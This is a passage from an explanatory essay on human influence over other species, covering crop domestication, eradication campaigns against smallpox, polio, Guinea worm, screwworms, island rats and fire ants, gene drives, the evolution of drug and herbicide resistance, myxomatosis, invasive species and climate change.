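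Biologists measure evolutionary success by the number of surviving descendants, and farmers had many more than hunter-gatherers did. *Sheep and wheat domestication in southwest Asia* concludes that domestication increased the evolutionary success of both humans and the species they domesticated. As with chickens, individual farmers may have lived worse lives while their populations grew.

There is little evidence that farming substantially changed human genes, which one would expect if wheat had domesticated humans in the way that humans domesticated wheat. Many people whose ancestors kept cattle or camels can digest milk as adults, but that has nothing to do with wheat. Some farming populations have extra copies of the gene for amylase, an enzyme that breaks down starch, and Spengler and colleagues call this one of the few remaining clear examples of humans adapting to crops. But Lord and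 colleagues cite research suggesting that selection for those extra copies began hundreds of thousands of years before farming. Purugganan doubts that humans are domesticated at all, because no other species has controlled human reproduction.

Harari and Pollan have a stronger case that humans depend on their crops, which is a separate question from whether humans benefit from them. *Symbiosis and the Anthropocene* (Hom and Penn, 2021) describes "symbiotic addiction", in which one species comes to depend heavily on another while gaining almost nothing from it. Early farming may have been partly like this. Once grain had made a village too large to live by hunting and gathering, its people had to keep farming, even if their foraging ancestors had eaten better. Today, billions of people would starve without cereals.

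Wheat depends on people much more than they depend on it. In 1882 scientists at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station, left part of a wheat field unharvested. Within about four years, weeds had crowded out all but a few stunted wheat plants. Losing wheat would cause a terrible famine, but people could live on other crops such as rice, maize and potatoes, as many societies that never grew wheat have done.

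The other asymmetry is that only humans make plans. The claim that wheat manipulated people is a metaphor for natural selection, in which plants that suited farmers left more seed. *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* notes that other animals also domesticate species, but that the prey and directed routes to domestication require intentional behaviour that researchers have seen only in humans. This difference may have had little effect on the crop during the first few thousand years of farming, because farmers did not plan the main changes in it either.

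Planned breeding has since made a large difference. In the 1950s the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug wanted wheat with short, stiff stems, because heavily fertilised wheat grew so tall that it fell over. His team in Mexico crossed local wheat with a line descended from a Japanese dwarf variety and selected the offspring for short stems, high yield and disease resistance. Farmers in India and Pakistan adopted the new wheat in the 1960s, and their harvests rose by about 60 percent between 1965 and 1970. The new varieties also depend more on people, since they compete poorly with tall weeds and need plenty of fertiliser to reach their full yield.

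## Deliberate attempts to eliminate a species

*Eradication* means the permanent removal of a species or disease, either worldwide or from a defined area such as an island. Eradication campaigns directly test human control over other species, because the organisers state their goal in advance and others can check whether they met it. The goal is demanding because a campaign that kills 99.9 percent of a pest still fails if the survivors can breed.

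People have usually failed when they tried to eliminate diseases and insects, even though they have driven hundreds of species extinct since 1500, mostly without meaning to.

### Smallpox and the vaccination threshold

A virus that lives only in people will die out if each infected person passes it on to fewer than one other person on average. Epidemiologists write R0 for the number of people whom one case would infect if nobody were immune. If a share v of the population is immune, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, each case infects R0 × (1 − v) people. This number falls below one when

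v > 1 − 1/R0

Most estimates of R0 for smallpox are between about 3.5 and 6. If it is 5, the threshold is 1 − 1/5, or 80 percent. With 90 percent of people immune, each case infects half a person on average, so 1,000 cases lead to 500, then 250, and to about one after ten rounds of infection, which take roughly five months. Measles spreads much more easily, with an R0 often put at 12 to 18, so its threshold is 92 to 94 percent.

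The formula can mislead when unvaccinated people live close together. In 1967 smallpox broke out in Abakaliki, a Nigerian town where most people were already vaccinated. Of the 32 people who fell ill, 30 belonged to a church that refused vaccination.

When the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, it planned to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the people in every affected country. Its teams later relied more on finding each case, isolating the patient and vaccinating everyone nearby. The American doctor William Foege had tried this in eastern Nigeria because vaccine was scarce, and by his account smallpox disappeared there with only about half the population vaccinated. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

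Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. It had no animal host. Nearly everyone who caught it developed an unmistakable rash, and patients rarely infected others before they were visibly ill. Searchers could show a picture of the rash to schoolchildren and learn in minutes whether a village had cases. Survivors were immune for life. The vaccine worked in a single dose, kept for weeks without refrigeration, and left a scar that showed who had received it.

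Laboratories in the United States and Russia still keep samples of the smallpox virus, so it is not extinct. In 1978, smallpox from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed a woman who worked in the same building.

Rinderpest, a cattle virus that killed most of the cattle in large parts of Africa in the 1890s, is the only other disease that people have eradicated worldwide. One dose of vaccine protected an animal for life, and no animal carried the virus for long. Buffalo and giraffes could catch rinderpest, but it died out among them once the cattle nearby were immune. Even so, the first African campaign failed. By the mid-1970s it had reduced the disease to a few pockets, but governments then cut back on vaccination and rinderpest spread across much of the continent again. The second campaign had a vaccine that lasted about a month without refrigeration, so herders could carry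 it to remote cattle and do the vaccinating themselves. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and international agencies declared the disease eradicated in 2011.

### Why polio persists

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative began in 1988, when polio was paralysing about 350,000 people a year, and aimed to eradicate the disease by 2000. It has eradicated two of the three types of wild poliovirus, type 2 by 2015 and type 3 by 2019 (Sadigh, Akbar and colleagues, *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*, 2022). Type 1 still spreads in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

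Pakistan has come close to eliminating polio more than once. It had 20 cases in 2022 and 6 in 2023, but 74 in 2024, according to Dawn's *Decline in polio cases in Pakistan during 2025* (2025). Arab News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026) reports 31 cases in 2025 and 12 by early December 2026. Cases are rising in Afghanistan, which had 21 in 2025. GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026) counted 35 there by 7 October 2026, and The Tribune's *Pakistan reports ninth polio case from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026) put the total at 50 a month later.

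Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so 50 cases suggest about 10,000 infections, nearly all unnoticed. Health workers can't vaccinate around infections they don't know about, so they test sewage, which can show that the virus is in a district but not who has it. In one week in October, GPEI reported one new case in Pakistan and eight positive samples from sewage and other environmental sources.

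In Pakistan, as in Abakaliki, high average vaccination coverage can leave a few places with enough unprotected people for a virus to spread easily. Estimates of R0 for polio are often around 5 to 7, which means that 80 to 86 percent of people must be immune to stop transmission. In December 2025 vaccinators reached 44.6 million of the 45.4 million children they targeted, or 98 percent. But one round does not protect every child, since the oral vaccine takes several doses, and the 800,000 missed children were not spread evenly across the country. Ten of Pakistan's 12 cases in 2026 were in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province, including four in Bannu, a district where vaccination teams cannot safely reach some children.

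Some obstacles are political. Arab News reports that militants and some hard-line clerics in Pakistan have spread a false claim that the polio vaccine causes infertility, and that armed groups attack vaccinators and their guards. In the first week of November 2026, gunmen killed two police officers on their way to protect a vaccination team and abducted several polio workers.

In Afghanistan, the Taliban suspended house-to-house polio vaccination in September 2024, so parents have to take their children to mosques and other sites. VOA's *Polio vaccination campaign begins in Afghanistan, as cases surge* (2026) quotes a former UNICEF officer who blames the rise in cases partly on this suspension, and also on malnutrition and a shortage of women vaccinators. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghan health officials instead blame the mass return of refugees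 from Pakistan. Pakistani officials, however, have traced three of Pakistan's cases to strains circulating in Afghanistan.

Infections from Pakistan are unlikely to be the main cause of the surge in Afghan cases, which more than doubled in a year when Pakistani cases fell by more than half. The virus probably crosses the border in both directions, and returning families are more likely than others to miss vaccination, but the suspension of house-to-house visits is a better explanation. The surge came more than a year after the suspension began, but some delay is to be expected because the number of unprotected children grows as more are born.

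The oral vaccine has also become a source of polio. It contains live, weakened virus, which vaccinated children can pass on. Where many children are unprotected, the weakened virus can circulate long enough to regain the ability to paralyse. In 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 64 cases of vaccine-derived polio by 7 October, compared with 8 in all of 2025. South Sudan had 19 and the Central African Republic had 5. The three countries' total of 88 was more than twice the 40 cases of wild polio worldwide. Injected vaccine avoids this problem because it contains no live virus, but it is less effective at stopping the virus from spreading where sanitation is poor.

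### Guinea worm

People get Guinea worm by drinking pond water that contains tiny crustaceans carrying the worm's larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long comes out through a painful blister in the skin. Many patients cool the blister in a pond, where the worm releases new larvae.

Guinea worm disease has no vaccine or drug. According to CBS News' *A year after Jimmy Carter's death, the disease he swore to eradicate*, the campaign has depended on persuading people to filter their drinking water through cloth, keep infected people and dogs out of ponds, and report every suspected case, often for a reward of $100 or more. About 3.5 million people a year had the disease when the Carter Center, the charity founded by former US president Jimmy Carter, took up the campaign in the 1980s. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) reports 10 cases in 2025,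 the fewest ever recorded, with four each in Chad and Ethiopia and two in South Sudan.

Most of the remaining Guinea worm infections are in animals. El Nuevo Día's *El mundo se acerca a la erradicación del gusano de Guinea humano* (2026) lists 445 infected animals in Cameroon in 2025, 147 in Chad, 70 in Angola and 21 in three other countries. The total of 683 is slightly higher than the year before, and amounts to 68 animals for every human case. Most are dogs, which probably catch the worm by eating raw fish and fish guts. Villagers can tie up an infected dog until the worm is out, and Chad's total fell by 47 percent in a year. They can't tie up wild baboons, which have also caught the worm in Ethiopia.

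When the campaign began, its planners thought the worm depended on people. If they had been right, it would probably be extinct by now. The campaign has prevented the disease in millions of people, but it has not yet eliminated the worm.

### Sterile flies and the screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle, deer, dogs and occasionally people. A female lays her eggs in a wound as small as a tick bite, and an untreated animal can die within a couple of weeks.

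Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture, noticed that female screwworms usually mate only once. If a female's one mate is sterile, none of her eggs hatch. Knipling proposed to breed the flies in factories, sterilise them with radiation and release them in such numbers that most wild females would mate with a sterile male. In a model that he published in 1955, the size of the next generation depends on the share of males that are fertile:

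next generation = r × N × N ÷ (N + S)

N is the number of wild males, S is the number of sterile males released, and r is the factor by which the population would grow without releases. Suppose a population has one million wild males and would hold steady without releases, so r is 1, and the campaign releases two million sterile males every generation.

| Generation | Wild males | Sterile males | Chance that a female's mate is fertile | Wild males in the next generation |
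|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1 in 3 | 333,333 |
| 2 | 333,333 | 2,000,000 | 1 in 7 | 47,619 |
| 3 | 47,619 | 2,000,000 | 1 in 43 | 1,107 |
| 4 | 1,107 | 2,000,000 | 1 in 1,807 | fewer than 1 |

An insecticide that killed two-thirds of the flies in every generation would work equally well at first but would need 13 generations to reduce a million flies to fewer than one. Poisoning and trapping get harder as the pest becomes rare, because people have to find the last few animals. Sterile males find the last females on their own, so releasing them becomes more effective as the population shrinks.

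Releasing sterile males can also fail completely. The wild population shrinks only if S is greater than (r − 1) × N. If the flies would multiply fivefold in a generation, reducing a population with a million wild males requires more than four million sterile ones. With only two million, the number of wild males grows to about 1.7 million, and a second release of two million falls even further short. The model also assumes that factory flies compete equally well for mates and that no fertile flies arrive from outside. Screwworms suited the method partly because even their thriving populations are sparse, so factories could produce enough flies to outnumber them.

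Knipling's colleagues cleared the Caribbean island of Curaçao in 1954 and then Florida. The United States declared the fly eradicated in 1966, but flies kept coming in from Mexico, and there were about 95,000 cases in 1972. American and Mexican officials decided to push the fly south to a border they could defend. They reached it in 2006, nearly fifty years after the work in Florida began. From then on, aircraft dropped sterile flies every week over eastern Panama, where the land is narrow, to stop flies from South America moving north.

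The barrier failed in 2023, when Panama's cases rose from about 25 a year to more than 6,500. The fly spread through Central America and reached Mexico in November 2024. Mexico had recorded more than 29,000 cases by June 2026, according to FOX 7 Austin's *U.S. New World Screwworm cases rise to 20 as Texas outbreak expands* (2026). The first case in the United States was in a three-week-old calf in Texas on 3 June.

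People probably moved the fly much of the way, since a truck can take a calf farther in a day than a screwworm usually flies in its life. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations blames the spread on increased movement of animals, illegal livestock trade, environmental pressures and gaps in surveillance. Focus Daily News' *Wildlife Health Alert* describes an infested cow found at a certified feedlot about 70 miles from the US border, apparently after coming from a part of southern Mexico where the fly was already present.

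The US outbreak is still growing. Detections fell sharply in August and September 2026, according to the South Texas broadcaster KEDT's *New World screwworm cases surge to 79* (2026), but rose to 36 in October and 104 in November. KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) counts 191 infested animals in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona by 29 November, with 97 infestations still active.

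Officials are releasing sterile flies again. The method cleared the whole region once, so it can presumably do so again, but it will take far more flies than the barrier did. In the 1980s a factory in southern Mexico could produce about 500 million a week. It closed after the fly was gone, and when the outbreak reached Mexico, the only factory left, in Panama, could make about 100 million a week.

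For most of four decades, Americans controlled whether screwworms lived in their country. That control depended on several governments continuing to pay for factories, aircraft and inspectors to fight a pest that most ranchers had never seen. The barrier was still operating when the fly got past it, so its failure was not due only to people giving up.

### Removing mammals from islands

Deliberate elimination has its best record on islands, where conservationists have spent decades removing the rats, cats and goats that sailors brought. In 2022, Dena Spatz and colleagues reviewed this work and counted 1,550 attempts to eradicate invasive vertebrates, mostly mammals, on 998 islands. They put the success rate at 88 percent.

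To remove rats, a helicopter usually drops poisoned cereal pellets along overlapping lines, so that every rat has some within its home range. The poison stops blood from clotting and takes several days to make a rat ill. A faster poison would work less well, because rats that felt sick after a nibble would avoid the pellets.

An attempt to eradicate rats with poison bait can fail if even a few survive. In 2011 a team dropped bait on Henderson Island in the South Pacific and killed nearly all of its tens of thousands of rats. Later genetic work suggested that only 60 to 80 survived, but within a few years there were as many rats as before.

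Eradication is harder on larger islands because there are more places to miss and the whole area needs treatment at about the same time. On South Georgia, near Antarctica, glaciers divided the island into sections that rats couldn't move between, so the team could treat one section at a time. They baited about 1,000 square kilometres between 2011 and 2015, and found no rats when they checked in 2018.

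Eradication is also harder where people live. Their children, pets and livestock might eat the bait, and rats may prefer the food in their kitchens and sheds. Residents can refuse to allow baiting, too. On Lord Howe Island, where about 350 people live, the argument over poisoning the rats lasted well over a decade before baiting began in 2019.

Rats can also come back, by boat or by swimming. Biologists in New Zealand once released a single radio-collared rat on a small rat-free island to see how quickly they could catch it. The rat avoided their traps and dogs for ten weeks, then swam 400 metres to another island. They caught it 18 weeks after its release.

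The 88 percent success rate therefore applies to islands where people thought they could succeed, most of which were small and had few or no residents. The rate would surely be lower for islands chosen at random, and it provides very little evidence about continents.

### Fire ants in the American South

The red fire ant, a stinging ant from South America, arrived in Alabama in the 1930s, probably in ships' cargo. In 1957 the US Congress paid for a campaign to eradicate it. Aircraft spread two long-lasting insecticides, heptachlor and dieldrin, over farms and woods in several states. The insecticides killed birds, fish and livestock, and Rachel Carson made the campaign one of the main examples in *Silent Spring*. From the 1960s, officials used a bait containing the insecticide mirex, which worker ants carried home to their queens. Regulators withdrew mirex in the 1970s because it was building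 up in wildlife and people.

Fire ants now live on several times as much land as they did when the campaign to eliminate them began. The biologist Edward O. Wilson called the campaign "the Vietnam of entomology". The insecticides also killed native ants, and fire ants resettled the empty ground faster. A large colony can produce thousands of winged queens in a year, each able to start a new colony after a single mating flight, and there was always untreated land next to treated land from which queens could fly in.

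New Zealand has eradicated the same species three times, because each time inspectors found it when there were only one or a few nests near a port or airport. The ant was no easier to kill there, but inspectors had only a few hectares to search instead of several states.

### Gene drives

An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half of its offspring. A *gene drive* is a piece of DNA that passes to more than half. The engineered version carries instructions for CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. In the cells that make eggs or sperm, CRISPR cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the gap by copying the drive into it. Nearly all the offspring then inherit the drive.

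If q is the share of gene copies that carry a perfect drive, and the drive does its carriers no harm, the share in the next generation is

1 − (1 − q)²

A gene drive that starts at a frequency of 1 percent reaches 2 percent after one generation, 28 percent after five and more than 99 percent after nine. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1 percent. A small release could therefore change a whole population, whereas sterile males have to outnumber wild males in every generation.

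Researchers at Imperial College London built a gene drive that could eliminate *Anopheles gambiae*, one of the main mosquitoes that carry malaria. They placed it in a gene called *doublesex*, which females need to develop normally. Females with two copies of the drive cannot bite or lay eggs, while males stay fertile and spread it. In 2018 the researchers reported that the drive had reached every mosquito in two caged populations within 7 to 11 generations and that both populations had died out. In 2021 a second trial, in larger cages meant to better resemble natural conditions, gave the same result in less than a year.

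An earlier drive by the same group had failed because the mosquitoes became resistant. Cells sometimes repair the cut by joining the loose ends, which can change the sequence so that CRISPR can no longer cut it. If the changed gene still works, mosquitoes that carry it have more offspring than the others and soon replace them. The researchers chose *doublesex* because almost any change to the target sequence breaks the gene, and they found no resistance that stopped the drive. But their cages held only hundreds of mosquitoes, and wild populations are many millions of times larger. A mutation too rare to appear in a cage could occur often enough in Africa to defeat the drive.

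No one appears to have released an engineered gene drive in the wild. Target Malaria, the research project behind much of this work, released sterile male mosquitoes in Burkina Faso in 2019 and another strain in August 2025, neither carrying a drive. The government shut the project down within days of the second release. As with polio, a gene-drive campaign would need the consent of governments and villagers, and mosquitoes carrying a drive would cross into countries that had refused.

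### Which species people can eliminate

The Australian researchers Mary Bomford and Peter O'Brien argued in 1995 that people can eradicate a pest only if they remove the animals faster than they breed, even when few are left; keep new ones from getting in; and use a method that reaches every animal that could breed. These conditions hold on many small islands, which is why the success rate there is so high. They rarely hold on a continent, or for a disease that can live in wild animals.

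International campaigns have tried to eradicate at least seven human diseases and have succeeded only with smallpox. The campaign against yellow fever, which began in 1915, became hopeless when doctors discovered that forest monkeys carried the virus. The malaria campaign eliminated the disease from dozens of countries in the 1950s and 1960s, but mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide DDT, the money ran out, and malaria resurged in many of the others. Early campaigns against hookworm and yaws, a disfiguring skin disease, also failed to eradicate them. Polio and Guinea worm may yet be eradicated, though both campaigns are decades past their original deadlines.

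This record probably understates human power, because people mostly try to eradicate species that thrive despite them. The species they wiped out by accident tended to breed slowly or to live only on one island. When people have set out to remove a large, slow-breeding animal, they have often succeeded with simple tools. Hunters had exterminated wolves in Britain by the eighteenth century. By the 1960s, bounties, traps and poison had removed wolves from nearly all of the United States outside Alaska. American government trappers used the same methods against coyotes, which breed faster and live more easily near people. The trappers killed millions of coyotes, but the species now lives in far more of North America than it did when the killing began.

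## Resistance, invasive species and other effects nobody intended

A poison that fails to eliminate a pest can make later generations harder to kill. The survivors tend to be the ones the poison harms least, and their offspring inherit the protection. Biologists call an inherited ability to survive a drug or poison *resistance*. It is a clear case of people having a large influence on a species but little control over it, because they cause resistance while trying to get rid of the pest.

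### How resistance spreads

Often a few organisms are already resistant to a chemical before anyone uses it. *Herbicide Resistance*, a page from the Weed Science Society of America, explains that a herbicide kills the susceptible plants and lets the resistant ones survive. Much the same happens with antibiotics and insecticides.

Suppose one weed in a million is resistant, and each treatment kills 90 percent of the others. If both kinds multiply equally fast between treatments, only the treatments change their proportions.

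| Treatments so far | Ordinary weeds for each resistant one | Resistant share | Share of all weeds that the next treatment kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 90% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 5 | 10 | 9% | 82% |
| 6 | 1 | 50% | 45% |
| 7 | 0.1 | 91% | 8% |

The farmer gets little warning, because each of the first five treatments kills about nine weeds in ten, but the eighth kills fewer than one in ten. A more effective herbicide would fail sooner. If it killed 99 percent of the ordinary weeds, half the survivors would be resistant after three treatments.

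Doctors can slow the evolution of resistance by using several drugs at once. If one bacterium in a million resists the first drug, one in a million resists the second, and the mutations are independent, only one in a trillion resists both. That is why tuberculosis patients take several drugs together. The method works less well if the bacteria already resist one of the drugs. Many bacteria can also pick up resistance genes from other bacteria, sometimes from a different species.

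Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimated that 1.14 million fewer people would have died in 2021 if drugs had still worked against every resistant infection, and 4.71 million fewer if none of those infections had happened. They expect the first figure to reach 1.91 million a year by 2050. The estimates for many countries come largely from statistical models, because hospitals there keep few records of resistance.

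The World Health Organization found that about one in six bacterial infections recorded in 2023 resisted the usual treatments, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Antibiotiques* (2026). Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance rose by more than 80 percent among people aged 70 and over. Among children under five, however, they fell from 488,000 to 193,000, because vaccination and better hygiene prevented many infections. People can therefore reduce the harm that resistant bacteria do without controlling how the bacteria evolve.

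The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now attributes more than 50,000 US deaths a year to drug-resistant infections, compared with 35,000 in its 2019 report. According to PhillyVoice's *Superbugs are becoming a bigger public health threat, CDC warns* (2026), the agency has changed its methods since then, so the true increase may be smaller.

Farmers have a similar problem with weeds. *The International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database* (Heap, 2026) lists 274 weed species that have evolved resistance to at least one herbicide. Weeds have evolved resistance to 21 of the 31 known ways that herbicides attack plants. The database does not measure how many fields have these weeds. Most resistant weeds still die if farmers switch to another type of herbicide, but weeds then begin to evolve resistance to the new one.

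### Driving evolution and directing it

Palumbi (2001), in *Humans as the world's greatest evolutionary force*, argued that technology and population growth have greatly sped up evolution in other species, especially pests, disease organisms and species that people harvest. Examples include drug-resistant HIV, insects that survive pesticides, and fish that change their growth and breeding under heavy fishing. Palumbi estimated that this evolution cost the United States $33 billion to $50 billion a year or more.

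Whether humans are the "greatest" force depends on the comparison. Living populations are a fairer basis for comparing speeds than fossils, because a species that changes quickly and then changes back shows little overall change across a million years. In 2009 Chris Darimont and colleagues found that animals and plants that people hunt, fish or gather had changed several times as fast as populations changing for natural reasons. This supports Palumbi on speed, at least for harvested species. Over the whole history of life, the cyanobacteria that filled the air with oxygen have a much stronger claim to being the greatest force.

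Humans can also drive evolution without directing it. In Harvard Magazine's *Exploding Evolution* (2001), Palumbi says that "a lot of the selective pressures we exert are accidental". For example, hospital staff used to spray operating rooms with antibiotics, which favoured resistant bacteria that could kill surgical patients.

People sometimes cause a species to evolve in the direction they don't want. During Mozambique's civil war, from 1977 to 1992, hunters killed about 90 percent of the elephants in what is now Gorongosa National Park, mostly for ivory and meat. They had less reason to shoot the minority of females that never grow tusks, and the share of tuskless females rose from about 18 percent to about 51 percent. Fishing fleets that take the largest fish can likewise favour fish that mature early and stay small. The breeder's equation applies to these animals as it does to chickens,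 but hunters and fishers remove the most valuable animals instead of breeding from them.

People could try to direct the evolution of wild species without choosing what those species become. Ehrlich (2001), in *Intervening in evolution*, proposed that society decide how much effort it owes to preserving options for future evolution. Keeping several large populations of an animal alive would help preserve its genetic variety, and natural selection would determine what became of that variety. This aim is more modest than designing a species, but the record of conservation suggests people would not meet it reliably.

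### Rabbits and the myxoma virus

European settlers brought rabbits to Australia in the 1800s, and the rabbits ruined crops, eroded soil and competed with livestock for grass. In 1950 scientists released the myxoma virus to reduce their numbers. The virus comes from South America, where it causes little more than a skin lump in its natural host, a forest rabbit called the tapeti. In European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, which at first killed 99.8 percent of those infected. Mosquitoes spread the virus, and rabbit numbers fell by over 90 percent, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*.

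*Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that slightly milder strains became the most common within two years, even though people kept releasing the deadlier virus. Mosquitoes pick up the virus from sores on living rabbits, so milder strains had more time to spread. If sores appear after a week, a strain that kills the rabbit on day 12 gives mosquitoes 5 days to spread the virus, while one that lets it live until day 22 gives them 15. But very mild strains spread poorly because they leave less virus in the skin. The strains that became dominant still killed 60 to 95 percent of infected laboratory rabbits.

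The rabbits were evolving too. The Australian virologist Frank Fenner and colleagues caught young wild rabbits after successive outbreaks and infected them with the same strain. The strain killed about 90 percent of the rabbits at first, but fewer than 30 percent of those caught after seven outbreaks.

*Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains that a virus evolves to be harmless only if doing less harm does not reduce its spread. Biologists once treated myxomatosis as an example of a disease evolving towards peaceful coexistence with its host. But once rabbits became resistant, a mild strain probably left too little virus in their skin for mosquitoes to pick up, so more aggressive strains regained the advantage. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* describes viruses from the 1990s that made the immune systems of laboratory rabbits collapse. Some of these viruses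 killed faster than the original strain. The virus is still changing, and *Capripoxviruses, leporipoxviruses, and orthopoxviruses* reports three separate lineages in samples from 2008 to 2017, one of which had evolved unusually fast.

The release saved farmers a great deal of money, and rabbits have never returned to their 1950 numbers. But the scientists could not maintain the first result or control how the virus and the rabbits evolved. Their successors were testing a second rabbit virus on an island off South Australia when it escaped to the mainland in 1995, before they had decided to release it.

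In 1952 a retired French doctor, Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, brought myxomatosis to Europe by infecting two rabbits to clear his own estate. Within a few years the virus spread across western Europe and killed most of the wild rabbits in France and Britain. In Britain the grass grew taller without rabbits to graze it. This cooled the soil and drove out a species of red ant whose nests shelter the caterpillars of the large blue butterfly. The butterfly, already in decline, disappeared from Britain in 1979. Armand-Delille's decision was probably decisive for millions of rabbits, and may have been for the butterfly too, although he wanted only to protect his estate.

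### Biological invasions

Ecologists call a species *alien* where people have brought it outside its native range, and *invasive* if it then spreads and does harm. People have established more than 37,000 alien species in new places, according to the *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) from IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity. More than 3,500 of these species have documented harmful effects. Researchers record about 200 new alien species every year.

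These invasions have contributed to 60 percent of recorded extinctions of animals and plants, and in 16 percent they were the only cause. About 90 percent of the extinctions in which invasions were a major cause happened on islands. The assessment estimates that invasions cost more than $423 billion in 2019, and that the documented cost has quadrupled every decade since 1970. Better records probably explain some of the increase, but the number of alien species has also grown along with trade.

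People introduced many of these species on purpose. Gardening and the plant trade brought in 46 percent of invasive alien plants. Other species travelled unnoticed in soil, cargo or the ballast water that ships carry for stability. Nearly 70 percent of marine invasive species arrived attached to ships and other surfaces. Even plants imported on purpose usually spread to places where nobody planted them. Ellis and colleagues estimate that invaders make up about 79 percent of the alien plant species in a typical landscape, crops 13 percent and ornamental plants 8 percent.

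The effects of an introduced species are hard to predict. The sea walnut, a comb jelly, helped destroy the Black Sea's anchovy fishery by eating the tiny animals that anchovies feed on, but it did not have this effect in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea. Some species also begin to spread only long after they arrive. On the west coast of the United States, a small non-native clam stayed scarce for over 50 years, until a non-native crab arrived and ate its main competitor. Before then, an inspector with decades of observations would have had good reason to call the clam harmless.

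The cane toad is a well-known case of a control measure that became a pest. In 1935 Australian sugar scientists imported about 100 toads from Hawaii to eat beetles whose larvae were destroying sugar cane roots. The larvae lived underground and the adult beetles mostly stayed out of reach on the plants, so the toads did little to reduce their numbers. The toads ate other insects instead and spread across northern Australia. They are poisonous at every stage of life and have killed so many quolls (cat-sized marsupial predators), large lizards and freshwater crocodiles that populations have crashed in many places.

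The toads also evolved as they spread. The fastest reached new areas first and bred with each other there, so toads at the front developed longer legs and more endurance. Their advance sped up from about 10 kilometres a year to around 50. Some native predators have since evolved too, including black snakes, which have become less likely to eat toads and better able to survive the poison.

Australians could have foreseen some of this. The entomologist Walter Froggatt warned at the time that the toad might become as great a pest as the rabbit, and the federal government briefly stopped further releases before allowing them to resume. Queensland had just had great success with a more selective animal, an Argentine moth whose caterpillars eat prickly pears. Scientists released the moth in the 1920s, and within about a decade it had cleared most of the cactus from an area about the size of the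 United Kingdom. The toad, by contrast, eats almost any small animal it can swallow.

Biological control has generally become safer since officials began to require tests of what an imported species will eat. Roy and colleagues report that it has worked in more than 60 percent of documented cases against alien plants and invertebrates. A third of the plants needed no further control, and in the best cases the control maintains itself. But even a selective species can later reach places where nobody wanted it. The prickly pear moth, for example, reached Florida in 1989 and now attacks native American cacti.

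### Climate change

Climate change affects far more species than any campaign or accidental introduction. The planet is now about 1.4 degrees Celsius warmer than in the late nineteenth century, mainly because people burn fossil fuels and clear forests. Many species have moved towards the poles, up mountains or into deeper water, but some have nowhere to go. The Bramble Cay melomys, a small rodent, lived only on a low island between Australia and New Guinea. Seawater repeatedly flooded the island and killed most of its plants, and nobody has seen the rodent since 2009.

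Reef corals are especially vulnerable to warming. They get most of their food from algae that live in their tissues, and they lose these algae if the water stays about a degree above its usual summer maximum for several weeks. The corals then turn white and may starve. In about two years from early 2023, this kind of heat reached more than four-fifths of the world's reef area. Some other species benefit from warming. In western Canada, milder winters let more mountain pine beetles survive, and from the 1990s the beetles killed pines across an area larger than England.

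People burn coal to produce energy, and the resulting warming kills corals and helps beetles as a side effect. These effects are unintended but no longer a surprise, because governments and oil companies have known for decades that emissions would warm the planet.

No country can stop global warming just by cutting its own emissions. China, the largest emitter, produces roughly 30 percent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. If China stopped emitting, the other 70 percent would still warm the planet. If every country stopped, warming would probably halt within a few decades, but temperatures would stay near their peak for centuries. One large country might be able to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. But the seas would continue to acidify, rainfall would change in ways that are hard to predict, and most of the cooling would disappear within a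 few years if the spraying stopped.

### Depending on species that nobody manages

People rely on many organisms they don't breed, feed or count. About three-quarters of the main food crops depend at least partly on animals for pollination. Farmers keep honeybees for this, but wild bees, flies and beetles do much of the pollinating. In a 2013 study of 41 crop systems worldwide, Lucas Garibaldi and colleagues found that extra visits by wild insects increased the share of flowers that set fruit about twice as much as the same number of extra visits by honeybees. Hiring more beehives may therefore not make up for the loss of wild insects.

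Losing every pollinator would make diets much poorer but would not end the supply of staple foods, because wind carries the pollen of maize, and wheat and rice mostly pollinate themselves. People can also pollinate some crops by hand, as fruit growers in parts of Sichuan, China, do with pear blossom, but it takes a great deal of labour.

Soil organisms would be much harder to replace. Hom and Penn list partnerships that benefit people, including those of bacteria that supply legumes with nitrogen and fungi that live with tree roots. Most land plants have such fungi, which supply them with phosphorus and other nutrients in exchange for sugar. Other microbes break down dead plants and dung, returning the nutrients to the soil. Factories can make nitrogen fertiliser, but nobody can replace everything that soil microbes do across a continent.

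People can easily overlook their dependence on another organism until it is missing. When British settlers brought cattle to Australia in 1788, they did not bring the beetles that bury cattle dung. Native dung beetles were used to the small, dry droppings of marsupials and left most of the cow pats on the pasture, where flies bred in them. Government scientists began to import dung beetles in 1968, and about half of the species they released have survived. The intervention succeeded, but it came 180 years after the cattle arrived and used species that had evolved elsewhere.

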